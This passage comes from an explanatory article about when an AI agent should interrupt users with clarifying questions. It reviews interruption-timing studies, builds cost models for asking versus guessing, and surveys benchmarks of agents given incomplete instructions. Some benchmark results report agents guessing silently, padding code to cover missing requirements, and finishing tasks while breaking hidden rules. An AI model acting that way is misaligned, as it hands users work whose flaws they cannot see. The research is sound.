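Even with a rough estimate of interruptibility, an agent has to choose when to deliver its question. It can interrupt the employee as soon as it needs the time zone, or show a quiet notice and let the employee decide when to open it. Software can also hold the question until a good moment or until a fixed time such as noon. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, calls these methods immediate, negotiated, mediated and scheduled, and was the first to compare all four in an experiment.

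### Four methods in one game

Thirty-six people played a video game in which diplomats jumped from an overrun embassy and the player moved stretcher-bearers beneath them. A diplomat had to bounce three times, at three different spots, to survive. In each round of four and a half minutes, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 interruptions arrived. Each interruption asked the player to match a coloured shape to one of two others, by shape or by colour. The matching task covered the whole game, which kept running.

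In the immediate version, each matching task appeared as soon as it arose. In the negotiated version, a flash announced each task, and the player pressed a key to open it or hide it again. The mediated version held tasks back while several diplomats were in the air, but let only about six pile up. The scheduled version showed all the waiting tasks every 25 seconds. In every version except the negotiated one, players had to finish all the waiting tasks before the game came back.

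| Goal | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Doing matching tasks promptly | Immediate | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Leaving no matching task undone | Immediate, mediated | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Matching accurately | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Switching tasks least often | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Pressing the fewest wrong keys | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
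| Pleasing the players | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

No method was best on every measure because players could see only one task at a time. Those who could postpone the matching tasks did better at the game, but they responded to those tasks later and left more of them undone. In McFarlane's example of one player's scores, the player saved 80 of 118 diplomats with no interruptions, 65 with negotiated ones, 46 with immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones. McFarlane recommends negotiation unless small delays are critical, in which case immediate interruption is better.

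The game put scheduled interruptions at an unusual disadvantage. About seven matching tasks built up every 25 seconds, and diplomats kept falling while the player cleared them. A budget memo doesn't change while the employee answers questions, so scheduling the questions should do less harm there. The mediated version saved no more diplomats than the immediate one, which may be partly because it measured how busy players were only by counting the diplomats on screen.

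Seventeen of the 36 players ranked negotiation first, but five ranked it last. Players tended to play best with the method they preferred, which is a reason to let users choose their method. Negotiating also takes effort. McFarlane cites earlier work by Katz in which people sometimes preferred an immediate interruption because deciding when to take it was not worth the effort. The same could easily be true of a permission prompt that takes three seconds to answer.

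### Breakpoints

Software that chooses when to ask a question can look for a breakpoint, a boundary between two steps of a task, where a person has little to hold in mind. Psychologists locate breakpoints by asking people to watch a recording of an activity and mark where one meaningful step ends and the next begins. Observers largely agree on where these boundaries fall. Iqbal and Bailey (2010) distinguish three sizes of breakpoint in *Oasis*. A programmer reaches a fine breakpoint when switching from editing code to compiling it, a medium one when moving to another file in the same project, and a coarse one when leaving the program to play music. For the employee, these might be finishing one figure, finishing a section and sending the memo.

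Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether it is better to interrupt people at breakpoints. They had 25 people mark the steps in recordings of three computer tasks. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would fall between steps that most people had marked, and the worst in the middle of steps that few had marked. Sixteen students then corrected documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications. An experimenter watched each student's screen remotely and triggered a full-screen window with a news paragraph for the student to title.

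| Rating | Random moment, compared with best | Worst moment, compared with best |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 43% higher | 56% higher |
| Frustration | 20% higher | 49% higher |
| Time pressure | 37% higher | 55% higher |

If annoyance is 56% higher at the worst moment than at the best, it is 36% lower at the best, not 56% lower as the paper's introduction states. The random column matters more for an agent, because an agent that ignores timing will interrupt at random moments rather than always at the worst ones. In that comparison, only the difference in time pressure was statistically significant. The video task probably made the worst moments look worse, because the window covered the clip.

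Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or on the resumption lag. The software recorded events only to the nearest second, so it could have missed differences as small as those in other laboratory studies. Iqbal and Bailey's earlier experiments did find shorter resumption lags at breakpoints, though the researchers had again chosen the moments by hand.

Iqbal and Bailey then had software find the breakpoints. Their system, Oasis, keeps a 30-second history of mouse, keyboard, window and program activity, and checks every few seconds whether the person has just finished a step. In a study they published in 2008, eight people wrote image filters and eight designed a leisure space for students, each for about two hours. Each person received 16 notifications, half of them relevant to the task. Oasis delivered each notification either immediately or at the next breakpoint it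 detected.

Waiting for a breakpoint delayed notifications by about 90 seconds on average, but it reduced frustration by 20% and the time people took to acknowledge a notification by 25%. The researchers also measured how long people took to resume their work, but their summary in *Oasis* does not report a reduction. Most of the measured benefit is therefore in how people felt, which C excludes when it is measured only in minutes.

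In tests, the software caught only 59% of the breakpoints in programming and 52% of those in diagram editing. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) reports that it also could not reliably tell their sizes apart, so participants labelled the sizes afterwards. Such a system can still be useful, partly because missing a breakpoint only delays the message until the next one.

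Participants wanted relevant notifications at fine or medium breakpoints, while they still had the task in mind, and general news at coarse ones. By that reasoning, the time-zone question should wait until the employee has sent the memo. If the employee is already working on sales figures, it should wait only until the end of a sentence. However, participants were stating a preference, and in the email experiment by Mark and colleagues, questions on the same topic caused no less stress than unrelated ones.

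### Waiting with a deadline

A breakpoint may not come for a long time, or the software may not detect it. Bounded deferral therefore holds a message until the person is free or a maximum wait has passed, whichever comes first. In Oasis, a program sending a notification specifies the size of breakpoint to wait for and the maximum wait. Based on the typical gaps in their recordings, Iqbal and Bailey suggest a maximum of 114 seconds for a fine breakpoint and 190 seconds for a coarse one.

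Oasis can also look for the coarsest breakpoint before the deadline. Suppose the employee reaches a medium breakpoint with 50 seconds left. If 12 of the last 40 medium breakpoints were followed by a coarse one within 50 seconds, the chance of a better moment is 30%. Oasis delivers the question now if that chance is below a preset threshold, and otherwise keeps waiting.

Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, estimated how long such waits would be. They analysed three days of logs from 113 people at Microsoft who had set rules for when they counted as busy, based on their computer activity and nearby conversation. The 4,803 busy periods lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds. Horvitz et al. treat these lengths as an upper bound on the wait, because a message can arrive partway through a busy period.

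That is true of each period but not of the averages. A message that arrives at a random busy moment is more likely to land in a long period than in a short one, so the average wait is:

average wait = (mean² + standard deviation²) / (2 × mean)

With the figures from the logs, this gives about 53 seconds, which is longer than the average busy period. The logs may make waiting look easier than it is, because they counted a person as free whenever that person's rule stopped applying. A rule based on having a word processor open could count someone as free during a ten-second look at a web page.

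The same researchers compared a week of two people's email with their busy periods. If alerts could have been delayed by up to four minutes, the number arriving at busy times would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. The researchers calculated these figures from logs, and neither person worked with the delays.

How long should the maximum wait be? Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, compare what another minute of waiting loses with what it might save. In their simplest model, a busy person has the same chance of becoming free at every moment, and waiting a little longer pays as long as:

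loss per minute of delay < λ × c

λ is the rate at which a busy person becomes free, and c is the extra time they lose if the agent interrupts them while they are busy. In the earlier example, the employee lost 3 minutes to a question while writing and 1 minute afterwards, so c is 2 minutes. If the employee becomes free after four minutes on average, λ is 0.25 per minute, and waiting is better as long as each minute of delay loses less than half a minute. In that example, each minute of delay lost only 0.06 minutes, so the agent should wait.

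In this model, a deadline never helps if the loss from delay is steady. The agent should either interrupt at once or wait until the person is free, however long that takes. A deadline helps when the loss will jump by enough to justify an interruption, for example because the agent is due to send the sales report at nine o'clock. In practice, a deadline also protects against a bad estimate of λ. Someone who has just entered a two-hour meeting is much less likely to become free in the next minute than the model predicts.

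### Batches and silence

Interrupting people on a schedule makes the interruptions predictable, though they may not come at the best moment. In *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, Kushlev and Dunn (2015) asked 124 adults to check their email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. Participants reported less daily stress in the limited week. They also found the limit hard to keep, according to UBC Psychology's *Checking your email less can help reduce stress*. They knew which week was which, so their expectations may have influenced their ratings.

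Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 people to receive their phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all, using an app to control delivery. People who got three batches a day felt more attentive, happier, more productive and less stressed than those who got notifications as usual. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a post about the experiment, notes that the researchers did not measure learning objectively.

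Switching notifications off entirely worked less well. The Conversation's *To improve digital well-being, put your phone down and talk to people* reports that people who received none had more fear of missing out. In a two-week workplace study by Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), some people checked their email more often once its notifications were off, while others seemed to concentrate better. If an agent never asks anything, users might similarly open its window every few minutes to see whether it is stuck.

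Unlike email, an agent's question may hold up work until someone answers it. If questions are delivered at nine, one and five, one that arises at a random time during the day waits two hours on average. That is acceptable if the agent can continue with other parts of the job, but not if it has to stop. However, a schedule, unlike a well-chosen moment, spares the employee from keeping some attention free for the next question, which Bailey and Konstan suspected their participants were doing.

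### Programming assistants that offer help

Two recent studies tested timing with software much closer to an agent. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues had 18 people program with three versions of an assistant. One responded only to requests, another also offered help unprompted, and the third, Codellaborator, did both and showed where it was working and what it was doing. Unprompted help made people more efficient than the request-only version but disrupted their work. Showing the assistant's activity reduced the disruption, so people may mind an interruption less when they can see it coming.

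In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days while an assistant in their code editor made 229 suggestions for improvements. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at a boundary in their work, such as just after a commit (recording a finished set of changes). They dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, for example after they had declined an edit, so they engaged with at most 38% of them.

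Developers also took 45.4 seconds to interpret well-timed unprompted suggestions, compared with 101.4 seconds for suggestions they had requested. Good timing may have shortened the interpretation, but people also tend to request help with harder problems, which take longer to think about. And a developer can ignore a suggestion without delaying the assistant, whereas an agent's question may hold up the job until someone answers it.

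### Sorting an agent's questions

These results suggest that the agent should begin by checking the instructions for gaps it can foresee and asking about them before it starts work, while the user is still there. The time-zone question belongs at this stage because "daily sales" depends on when a day begins. C is low at this point because the user has not yet started on the memo.

Other questions only come up during the work. The agent should send one immediately if a few minutes' delay could do serious harm, or if the user is watching and isn't busy with anything else. For example, the agent might notice that one shop's sales have tripled overnight just as the report is about to go to the whole sales team. If the agent can work for hours without an answer, as with a question about the order of the columns, it should save the question for a bundle. Anything in between should wait for a breakpoint,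 with a deadline set before the missing answer starts to hold up the job. Whether to subtract returned goods from the totals might be one of these questions, because the answer becomes less useful as the agent does more work without it.

| When to ask | Which questions | Sign that the choice has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Those the agent can foresee | The user replies "it depends", or the agent never uses the answer |
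| Immediately | Those where minutes matter, or any question while the user is watching | The user puts most of them off until later |
| At a breakpoint, with a deadline | Those that will soon hold up the work | Most questions reach the deadline without a breakpoint |
| In a bundle at set times | Those that can wait for hours | The agent has to redo work when the answers arrive, or the user keeps checking between bundles |

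While a question is waiting, the agent can show a small marker that the user may open early. This adds negotiation to the other methods and spares the user from checking whether the agent is stuck. If people ignore the marker until the deadline nearly every time, either the marker is too easy to miss or the questions are not worth asking.

An agent that can't see the user's other programs can still detect some breakpoints, without a camera, microphone or record of keystrokes. Someone who opens the agent's window, sends it a message or finishes reviewing its work has already turned away from whatever else they were doing, so a question asked at that point causes no extra switch. If the user doesn't come back, the question's deadline applies.

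Designers should be cautious about using a more sophisticated method of timing questions until it works well. *Effective Notification Systems Depend On User Trust* describes an experiment in which unreliability could lead people to abandon a notification system, and they kept avoiding it even after it improved. A user who turns off an agent's questions after a bad first week may therefore never find out that its timing got better.

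## Pricing an agent's question

Good timing can make a question cheaper, but the agent still has to know whether the question is worth asking at all, and for that it needs a value for C. The agent that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Value of Information* estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a fixed cost for asking, and asks the question with the highest positive result. A single fixed cost treats a user who is watching the agent the same as one who is halfway through a budget memo. It is more useful to build the price from parts:

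C = t + b × R + errors + waiting

| Term | Meaning | Studies that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| t | Minutes the person spends reading and answering | Logs of how quickly people respond to prompts |
| b | Chance that the person is in the middle of other work | Spot checks at random moments, or logs of what people do while an agent runs |
| R | Minutes the person loses getting back to that work | Laboratory experiments on resumption lag, with field logs as an upper limit |
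| Errors | Extra mistakes in that work, in minutes of repair | Experiments that count slips after an interruption |
| Waiting | Harm from the delay to the agent's task, in the same minutes | Logs of reply times, plus a judgement about urgency |

R stood for repair time in the earlier formula for errors. Here it means only the time lost getting back to work.

The closest measurements for t are the interpretation times in the field study by Kuo and colleagues, about 45 seconds for unprompted suggestions and 101 for requested ones. These times run from when the code appeared to when the developer accepted or copied it, so they leave out the time to notice and open a suggestion, as well as every suggestion that nobody used. Wording also matters, and *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an extra penalty for questions that are hard to read.

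Evidence on b varies with the setting. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, 16 people used an ordinary agent whose median wait was 76 seconds. They left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs. The logs did not record phone use, and one participant picked up a phone while keeping the tab open, so the true share of waiting time spent on other things was probably higher. It may also be higher in longer jobs, where people have more reason to start something else.

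Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, asked office workers at random moments whether they were busy. They said yes 73% of the time, even though they were told to click "Busy" only if they wouldn't stop at once for an alert they knew was urgent. A value of 0.6 for b lies between the two results, but neither study matches the situation of an employee whose agent works in the background for half an hour.

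### The sales report in minutes

Suppose the agent asks about the time zone while the employee is at their desk. Reading and answering takes 1 minute, and there is a 60% chance that the employee is in the middle of the memo or some other work. The agent can lay out the report's page in the meantime, so waiting adds nothing. C then depends mainly on R:

| R in minutes | Where the value comes from | C without errors | C with errors |
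|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Laboratory resumption lags, with a generous allowance | 1.15 | 1.51 |
| 5 | An assumption | 4 | 4.36 |
| 25 | Return time misread as recovery time | 16 | 16.36 |

The first row uses 15 seconds, about eight times what each interruption added in the tank game, because a memo may be harder to resume. The 5-minute row shows what C would be if office workers needed minutes to recover from a short question, which no experiment has established. The last row uses the 25-minute return time from the office field study. People spent most of that time on other activities, so counting it all as recovery is an error, and the row falls outside the plausible range for C.

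The last column assumes that interrupting the employee mid-task raises the chance of a mistake by 2 percentage points, and that the mistake takes 30 minutes to find and repair. The expected loss is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 minutes. The question can only disturb work that is under way, so we multiply 0.6 by b to get 0.36 minutes. In the first row, this is more than twice the 0.15 minutes that recovery contributes, so a designer who worked only on speeding up recovery would be ignoring the larger term.

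If R is 5 minutes and we ignore errors, the question takes 1 minute when the employee is between tasks and 6 minutes when they are writing. An agent that can tell these two situations apart should use a value of b close to 0 or 1.

### Watching or away

If the user is only watching the agent, b is zero, so R and the error term drop out, and C is 1 minute whether recovery would have taken 15 seconds or 5 minutes. C excludes the time spent watching because the user spends it whether or not the agent asks.

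Designers can also lower b. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* tested Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's own where people can ask about the work and plan the next step. People spent 13% of the waiting time on other tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. If R is 5 minutes, that reduces b × R from 1.75 minutes to 0.65. The real reduction may be smaller, because a question also interrupts someone absorbed in Sidecar, and participants reported a higher mental workload with it.

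For a user who is away, b is close to zero as well, because they will answer when they next check on the agent. Waiting then makes up most of C. It depends on how long the agent sits idle, which can be much less than the time to the reply if the agent has other work. In the model by Wang and colleagues, where the person is available in any given hour with probability a and the agent has x hours of work that doesn't need the answer, the average is:

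expected idle hours = (1 − a)ˣ / a

The top of the fraction is the chance that nobody has answered by the time the other work runs out, and 1/a is the average wait from then on. In the earlier example, with a one-in-eight chance of a check-in each hour, six hours of other work would reduce the average idle time from 8 hours to 0.449 × 8, or about 3.6 hours. This is more than 8 − 6 = 2 hours because some replies come long before the work runs out and others long after.

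At the rate assumed earlier, each minute of waiting counts as 0.06 minutes of the employee's time, so an idle hour counts as 3.6 minutes.

| Situation | t | b × R | Errors | Waiting | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Working on something else, R = 0.25 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.51 |
| Working on something else, R = 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.36 | 0 | 4.36 |
| Away, agent has six hours of other work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12.9 | 13.9 |
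| Away, agent has nothing else to do | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28.8 | 29.8 |

The last two rows depend almost entirely on the assumed rate. If nobody needs the report until next week, the rate is zero and C is 1 minute. A deadline calls for a different calculation. Suppose the report must go out in eight hours, the agent could finish it as soon as a reply came, and a late report would take an hour of the employee's time. The chance of no reply within eight hours is (7/8)⁸, or 34%, so the waiting term is about 21 minutes. A constant hourly chance of a reply also poorly describes someone who sleeps until seven and then checks all their messages at once.

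Having other work to do can make it sensible for an agent to ask sooner. Suppose the time zone might be in last year's report. An agent with nothing else to do should probably look there first, since it would otherwise sit idle while waiting for an answer. An agent that still has to lay out the page can ask at once and do the layout while it waits, whereas searching would take time away from the layout. In one example from Wang and colleagues, adding one unit of other work made it better to ask first, and the chance that the person would end up answering rose from 50% to 75%.

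The agent may also find the answer while its question is pending. If it then withdraws the question, it saves t, but it saves b × R only if the employee has not yet turned to look. Wang and colleagues similarly count the burden of the alert as soon as the agent sends it, and the burden of the answer only when the person gives one.

Agents can respond to these differences without doing the arithmetic. *LHAW* (2026), a test that removes information from long tasks, described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in several ways, including as a supervisor and as a busy executive whom the agent should not disturb. The agent reached 64.9% of the tasks' checkpoints with the supervisor and 56% with the executive, but each question to the executive improved the result more. The description changed the agent's behaviour sensibly, but an agent told only that the user is "very busy" can't know whether a question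 will take two minutes of the user's time or twenty.

### Measuring a team's own inputs

A team can replace most of these assumptions with its own measurements. To measure t and R, the software needs to record when the person opens the question, when they answer it, and when they first act in the program they had left. The time from opening to answering is t. The time from answering to that first action, minus any unrelated work and the person's normal pause between two actions, is R. Recording that action requires tracking activity outside the agent's window, as Iqbal and Horvitz did, so it should require the person's consent.

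The edit lags that Parnin and Rugaber measured show how much such times can vary. The median lag was between one and five minutes when programmers resumed in the section of code they had last edited, and between five and fifteen minutes when they looked at other code first. Unlike Parnin and Rugaber's recordings, an agent's log shows exactly when the question arrived and when the person answered it.

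Total working time is a poor substitute for these timestamps. In the email experiment by Mark and colleagues, people sped up to compensate for the supervisor's questions. Calculating R from their total working time would give about minus 15 seconds, so a question that took 15 seconds to answer would appear to add no time.

Short surveys can supply b, but each survey question is also an interruption. For two weeks, Kapoor and Horvitz had 37 people each run one of four versions of BusyBody, the program that asks users how interruptible they are. One version asked at random moments. The most selective version asked only if the answer was likely to improve its predictions by more than the interruption cost, which the researchers set at $2 when the person was busy and $1 when they were not. This version also dropped old answers that no longer fitted the person's situation.

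The selective version asked 4.65 questions a day, while the random one asked 21.35, and its predictions were about as accurate. Users rated its annoyance at 4.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the random version. But the selective version is unsuitable for estimating b, because it avoids busy moments. Its users said they were busy 47% of the time, compared with 73% in the random group. With t at 1 minute and R at 5, setting b to 47% instead of 73% would reduce C from about 4.7 minutes to 3.3.

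A small number of random checks is better. If the answers were independent, 100 of them would estimate b to within about 10 percentage points. Ten people answering twice a day would provide that many in a week. At 6 seconds per answer, the survey would take 25 minutes of the team's time if R is 15 seconds, and more than five hours if R is 5 minutes. People should report only their state at that moment, because they are bad at remembering how often things happen. In Kapoor and Horvitz's study, the random group received more questions per hour than two other groups but recalled fewer.

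Logs and surveys can't show that a question caused the delay that followed it, because an agent may ask more on difficult days, when people are also slower for other reasons. A trial that randomises delivery can separate the effect of a question from the effect of a difficult day. *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that randomised message delivery to 1,255 users of a workplace wellbeing app over 89 days. Each day, the software picked one of six times, such as 12:30 or 18:30, checked that the person was available, and then sent a health message or nothing with equal probability.

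A team could do the same with an agent's less urgent questions. When the agent has a question and the person is at their desk, the software would randomly either deliver it immediately or hold it for half an hour. The difference in how much of their own work people finish in that half hour measures the full time the question takes, including answering and recovery. To compare delivery times, the software could choose randomly between now, the next breakpoint and noon.

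Such trials need a lot of data to detect small effects. In the app trial, a message made people 3.9% more likely to record their habits and feelings within a day. The estimated effect was 8.7% at weekends and 2.5% on weekdays, but even with that many users, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. If the time lost to an agent's questions has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect would need about 100 questions in each group to find a 2-minute difference, and about 1,600 to find a half-minute difference. Ten people who each get five questions a day would supply enough for the smaller trial in four working days and for the larger one in about three months. Detecting a rise in mistakes from 2% to 4% would take about 1,100 questions in each group, and somebody would also have to find the mistakes.

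Measuring stress needs a different experimental design, because stress can last well beyond one question. In their experiment on batching notifications, Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned people, rather than moments, to conditions and used daily diaries to record how participants felt.

### False precision

A figure like 4.36 minutes comes from multiplying one guess by another, though it looks like a measurement. It is therefore best to carry a range through the calculation and see whether the decision changes. Suppose t is between 0.5 and 2 minutes, b is between 0.35 and 0.75, R is between 0.25 and 5 minutes, and a possible mistake adds between 0 and 0.6 minutes when the person is busy. C is then between 0.6 and 6.2 minutes.

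That range is wide but often good enough. If guessing would lose 20 minutes on average, after allowing for the chance that the guess is right, the agent should ask wherever C falls in the range. If guessing would lose 10 seconds, it should guess. The team needs better numbers only when the expected loss falls inside the range, for example at 3 minutes. It should measure R first, because C varies by almost 3 minutes across R's range when b is 0.6. The value of b matters much less if R turns out to be only a few seconds.

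The calculation can also be run backwards to find a break-even point. Zhang and colleagues don't know how highly each user values their own attention, so they report the value at which two ways of asking would be equally good, and readers can judge whether their own users fall above or below it. For the time-zone question, suppose guessing would lose 10 minutes on average. With t at 1 and b at 0.6, and leaving out errors and waiting, R would have to exceed 15 minutes before guessing lost less time than asking. The only measures of R that long come from field studies, and they may include time spent on other work.

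Some evidence suggests that rough inputs can be good enough. Wang and colleagues gave their method wrong values for the person's availability and for the chances of finding an answer in the records. Its average cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74% above the best possible, though it was 10.26% above in the worst single case. They did not test wrong values for the costs of alerting the person, getting an answer or waiting, which make up C.

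A range also can't correct for what the formula omits, which is mainly stress. When the questions are stressful, including stress would raise C. That would strengthen the case for guessing where guessing is already better, and it could reverse the decision where asking is better by only a minute.

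## Pricing a wrong guess

L, the loss from a wrong guess, has to be an average too, because the same mistake can take two minutes or two days to fix, depending mostly on when somebody notices it. The average covers only wrong guesses.

### The parts of L

Suppose the agent counts days in UTC and finishes the sales report. The employee sees surprisingly low Saturday sales at a shop that is busiest on Saturday evenings. She spends 10 minutes working out that the evening's sales were counted as Sunday's, and another 10 explaining to the agent how the company defines a business day and which totals depend on it. The agent rebuilds the report, and she spends 20 minutes checking the new version, so L is 40 minutes.

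The employee would have reviewed the first version even if the guess had been right, so only the second review counts toward L. The new instructions include the answer the agent could have asked for at the start, so the wrong guess only postponed that minute of work. If discovering the mistake interrupts the employee's work on the budget memo, the time needed to return to it also counts.

These minutes are assumptions. Benchmarks that test agents with missing information record whether the work passes or fails, and those described below don't measure how long a person takes to find and repair the mistake. There is some evidence about the separate parts.

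Errors are easiest to notice while the agent is still working. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Those users probably caught some wrong assumptions early, but the figure doesn't show how many they missed.

Review time depends on the kind of work. Anthropic points out that people can run software to see whether it works, but checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Guessing can also leave more to review. In *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build websites, models tended to write extra code to make up for missing requirements instead of asking about them.

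Usually, only a small part of L is wasted computing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on the same tasks with complete and incomplete instructions. When the instructions were unclear about which data or tools to use, agents used about 67,000 more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that costs 33 cents, the same as 40 seconds of the employee's time at $30 an hour. Waiting for the agent to redo the work can matter more. At the rate assumed earlier for an idle agent, an hour of rebuilding counts as 3.6 minutes of the employee's time.

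### When the error surfaces a month later

A wrong time zone can easily go unnoticed in the first review. It moves each evening's sales to the next day without losing any, so a month's total is off only by the difference between two evenings' sales, and someone who checks the report against the monthly accounts may see nothing odd.

If the employee discovers the error after 30 daily reports, the month itself doesn't count towards L, but the employee has much more to correct. All the figures in the table are assumptions.

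| Part of L, in minutes | Found at the first review | Found a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and diagnosing | 10 | 45 |
| Giving new instructions | 10 | 15 |
| Reviewing again | 20 | 60 |
| Telling people and revisiting decisions | 0 | 120 |
| Total | 40 | 240 |

Diagnosis takes longer because the employee has forgotten the details of the job and has to rule out other causes, such as a fault in the shops' tills. The second review covers a sample of the 30 corrected reports as well as the new version. The largest item is correcting work that other people based on the old figures. A manager may have put extra staff on Sundays because Sunday looked busy, and somebody now has to explain the mistake and redo the rota.

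Late discoveries can account for most of the average L even if they are uncommon. If the employee catches the error at the first review 70% of the time and a month later the other 30%, the average L is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 240 = 100 minutes. A designer who asks users how long they usually take to fix a wrong guess will probably hear something closer to 40 minutes.

Some errors are never discovered, so nobody spends time repairing them. If L counted only repair time, it would be zero for these errors, even though the shop would keep overstaffing its Sundays. If such errors are likely, L should also include a rough guess at the harm from the bad decisions they cause.

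### How often missing information makes agents fail

Gaps in instructions are common even when people try to avoid them. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found that 29 of the 113 task prompts in the DeepSWE benchmark omitted a requirement, even though the prompts were written from scratch and reviewed.

To measure the effect of such gaps, researchers usually take a task that agents can do, remove details from the instructions and see how far the success rate falls. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write vaguer summaries of 500 real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Agents received the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and access to a simulated user who knew the full issue. Talking to the user raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to the summary alone, equivalent to going from, say, 30% of tasks to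 52%. With the user's help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full instructions, while an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 54%.

The researchers had to require asking, because the models otherwise guessed on most issues. The summaries also left out more than people usually do, and real vague issues contained more error messages and code that an agent could use as clues.

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) used an underspecified version of the same benchmark. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent watched for missing information while another wrote the code, and the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks. A single agent that could ask questions solved 61.2%. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the study, the same model solved 54.8% when it could not ask and 70.4% with full instructions.

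Other benchmarks show a much larger drop. For *ClarEval* (2026), Li, Wu and Chang took 750 programming problems and made three vague versions of each, by removing the goal, removing technical requirements or replacing a precise term with a loose one. GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the clear problems but only 8.9% of the vague ones. It did worst on the problems with loose terms, solving 6.7%. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 164, the size of the original HumanEval benchmark, so this comparison may not have covered all 750. GPT-4o is also an old model. The researchers tested eleven others, most of them newer, but only on how well they asked questions.

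For *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students deleted one to three smaller details from each of 419 programming tasks, such as a quantity's unit, how to break a tie or the output for an empty case. Success rates fell substantially for all the models tested. Giving the models the missing details recovered most of the loss, though they still did slightly worse than when they had complete instructions from the start.

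The most recent results come from Huang and colleagues, who ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks. They tested each model with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees), for a total of 20,160 runs. One task is a sales report whose instructions may not say which data source is authoritative. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and obeyed every rule in the full instructions, including rules it had never seen.

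| Study and model | What was missing | Success with full instructions | Success without it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Schuster, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Details of a software issue | 70.4% | 54.8% | 15.6 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | Goal, requirements or a precise term | 89.0% | 8.9% | 80.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, five models | Goal | 76.5% | 12.5% | 64.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, five models | Context, such as the data source | 76.5% | 19.4% | 57.1 |
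| Huang and colleagues, five models | Constraints | 76.5% | 0% | 76.5 |

Some of the failures in the last three rows were not wrong guesses. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal usually counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimate that with answers, success would have been 36.6% for missing goals, 29.1% for missing context and 3.2% for missing constraints. Even then, success would have dropped by about 40, 47 and 73 percentage points. The researchers also supplied tools that led to the wrong data or broke the hidden rules, which probably made wrong guesses more likely than in ordinary work.

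The result for tasks with missing constraints is the most worrying for L. Agents finished 77.5% of them, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke at least one hidden rule in every task they finished. Users have little reason to look for problems in finished work, so they are likely to discover these errors late.

The drops probably range from 16 points to 80 partly because some tasks give the agent more to consult than others. A software project contains code, tests and error messages, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 4 explore the code extensively and try several solutions when details were missing. A short programming problem with its goal removed offers almost nothing to explore. An agent with access to last year's sales reports is in a position more like the software project, while one starting from a single sentence is closer to the short problem. The models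 may also have seen some of the public software issues in training, which would make guessing look safer than it is.

Newer models still guess most of the time. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the *ClarifyCodeBench* tasks, GPT-5.5 asked for only 15% of the missing details, Grok 4.5 for 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32%. All three ran at a low reasoning setting, with a plain prompt that let them ask questions. Fang and colleagues argue that wrong assumptions become harder to correct as later work builds on them, but they don't measure this.

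### Learning the missing fact partway through

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, come closer to measuring it. They took 84 incomplete tasks from *LHAW* and supplied the missing fact in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned...", sent after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. In two other conditions, the agent had the fact from the start or never got it. With three attempts per condition and three or four models, there were just over 6,000 runs. The agents could not ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they recognised that a fact was missing.

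The researchers expected timing to matter because some of an agent's work depends on the missing fact and some doesn't. They express this as a limit:

value of the answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depends on it)

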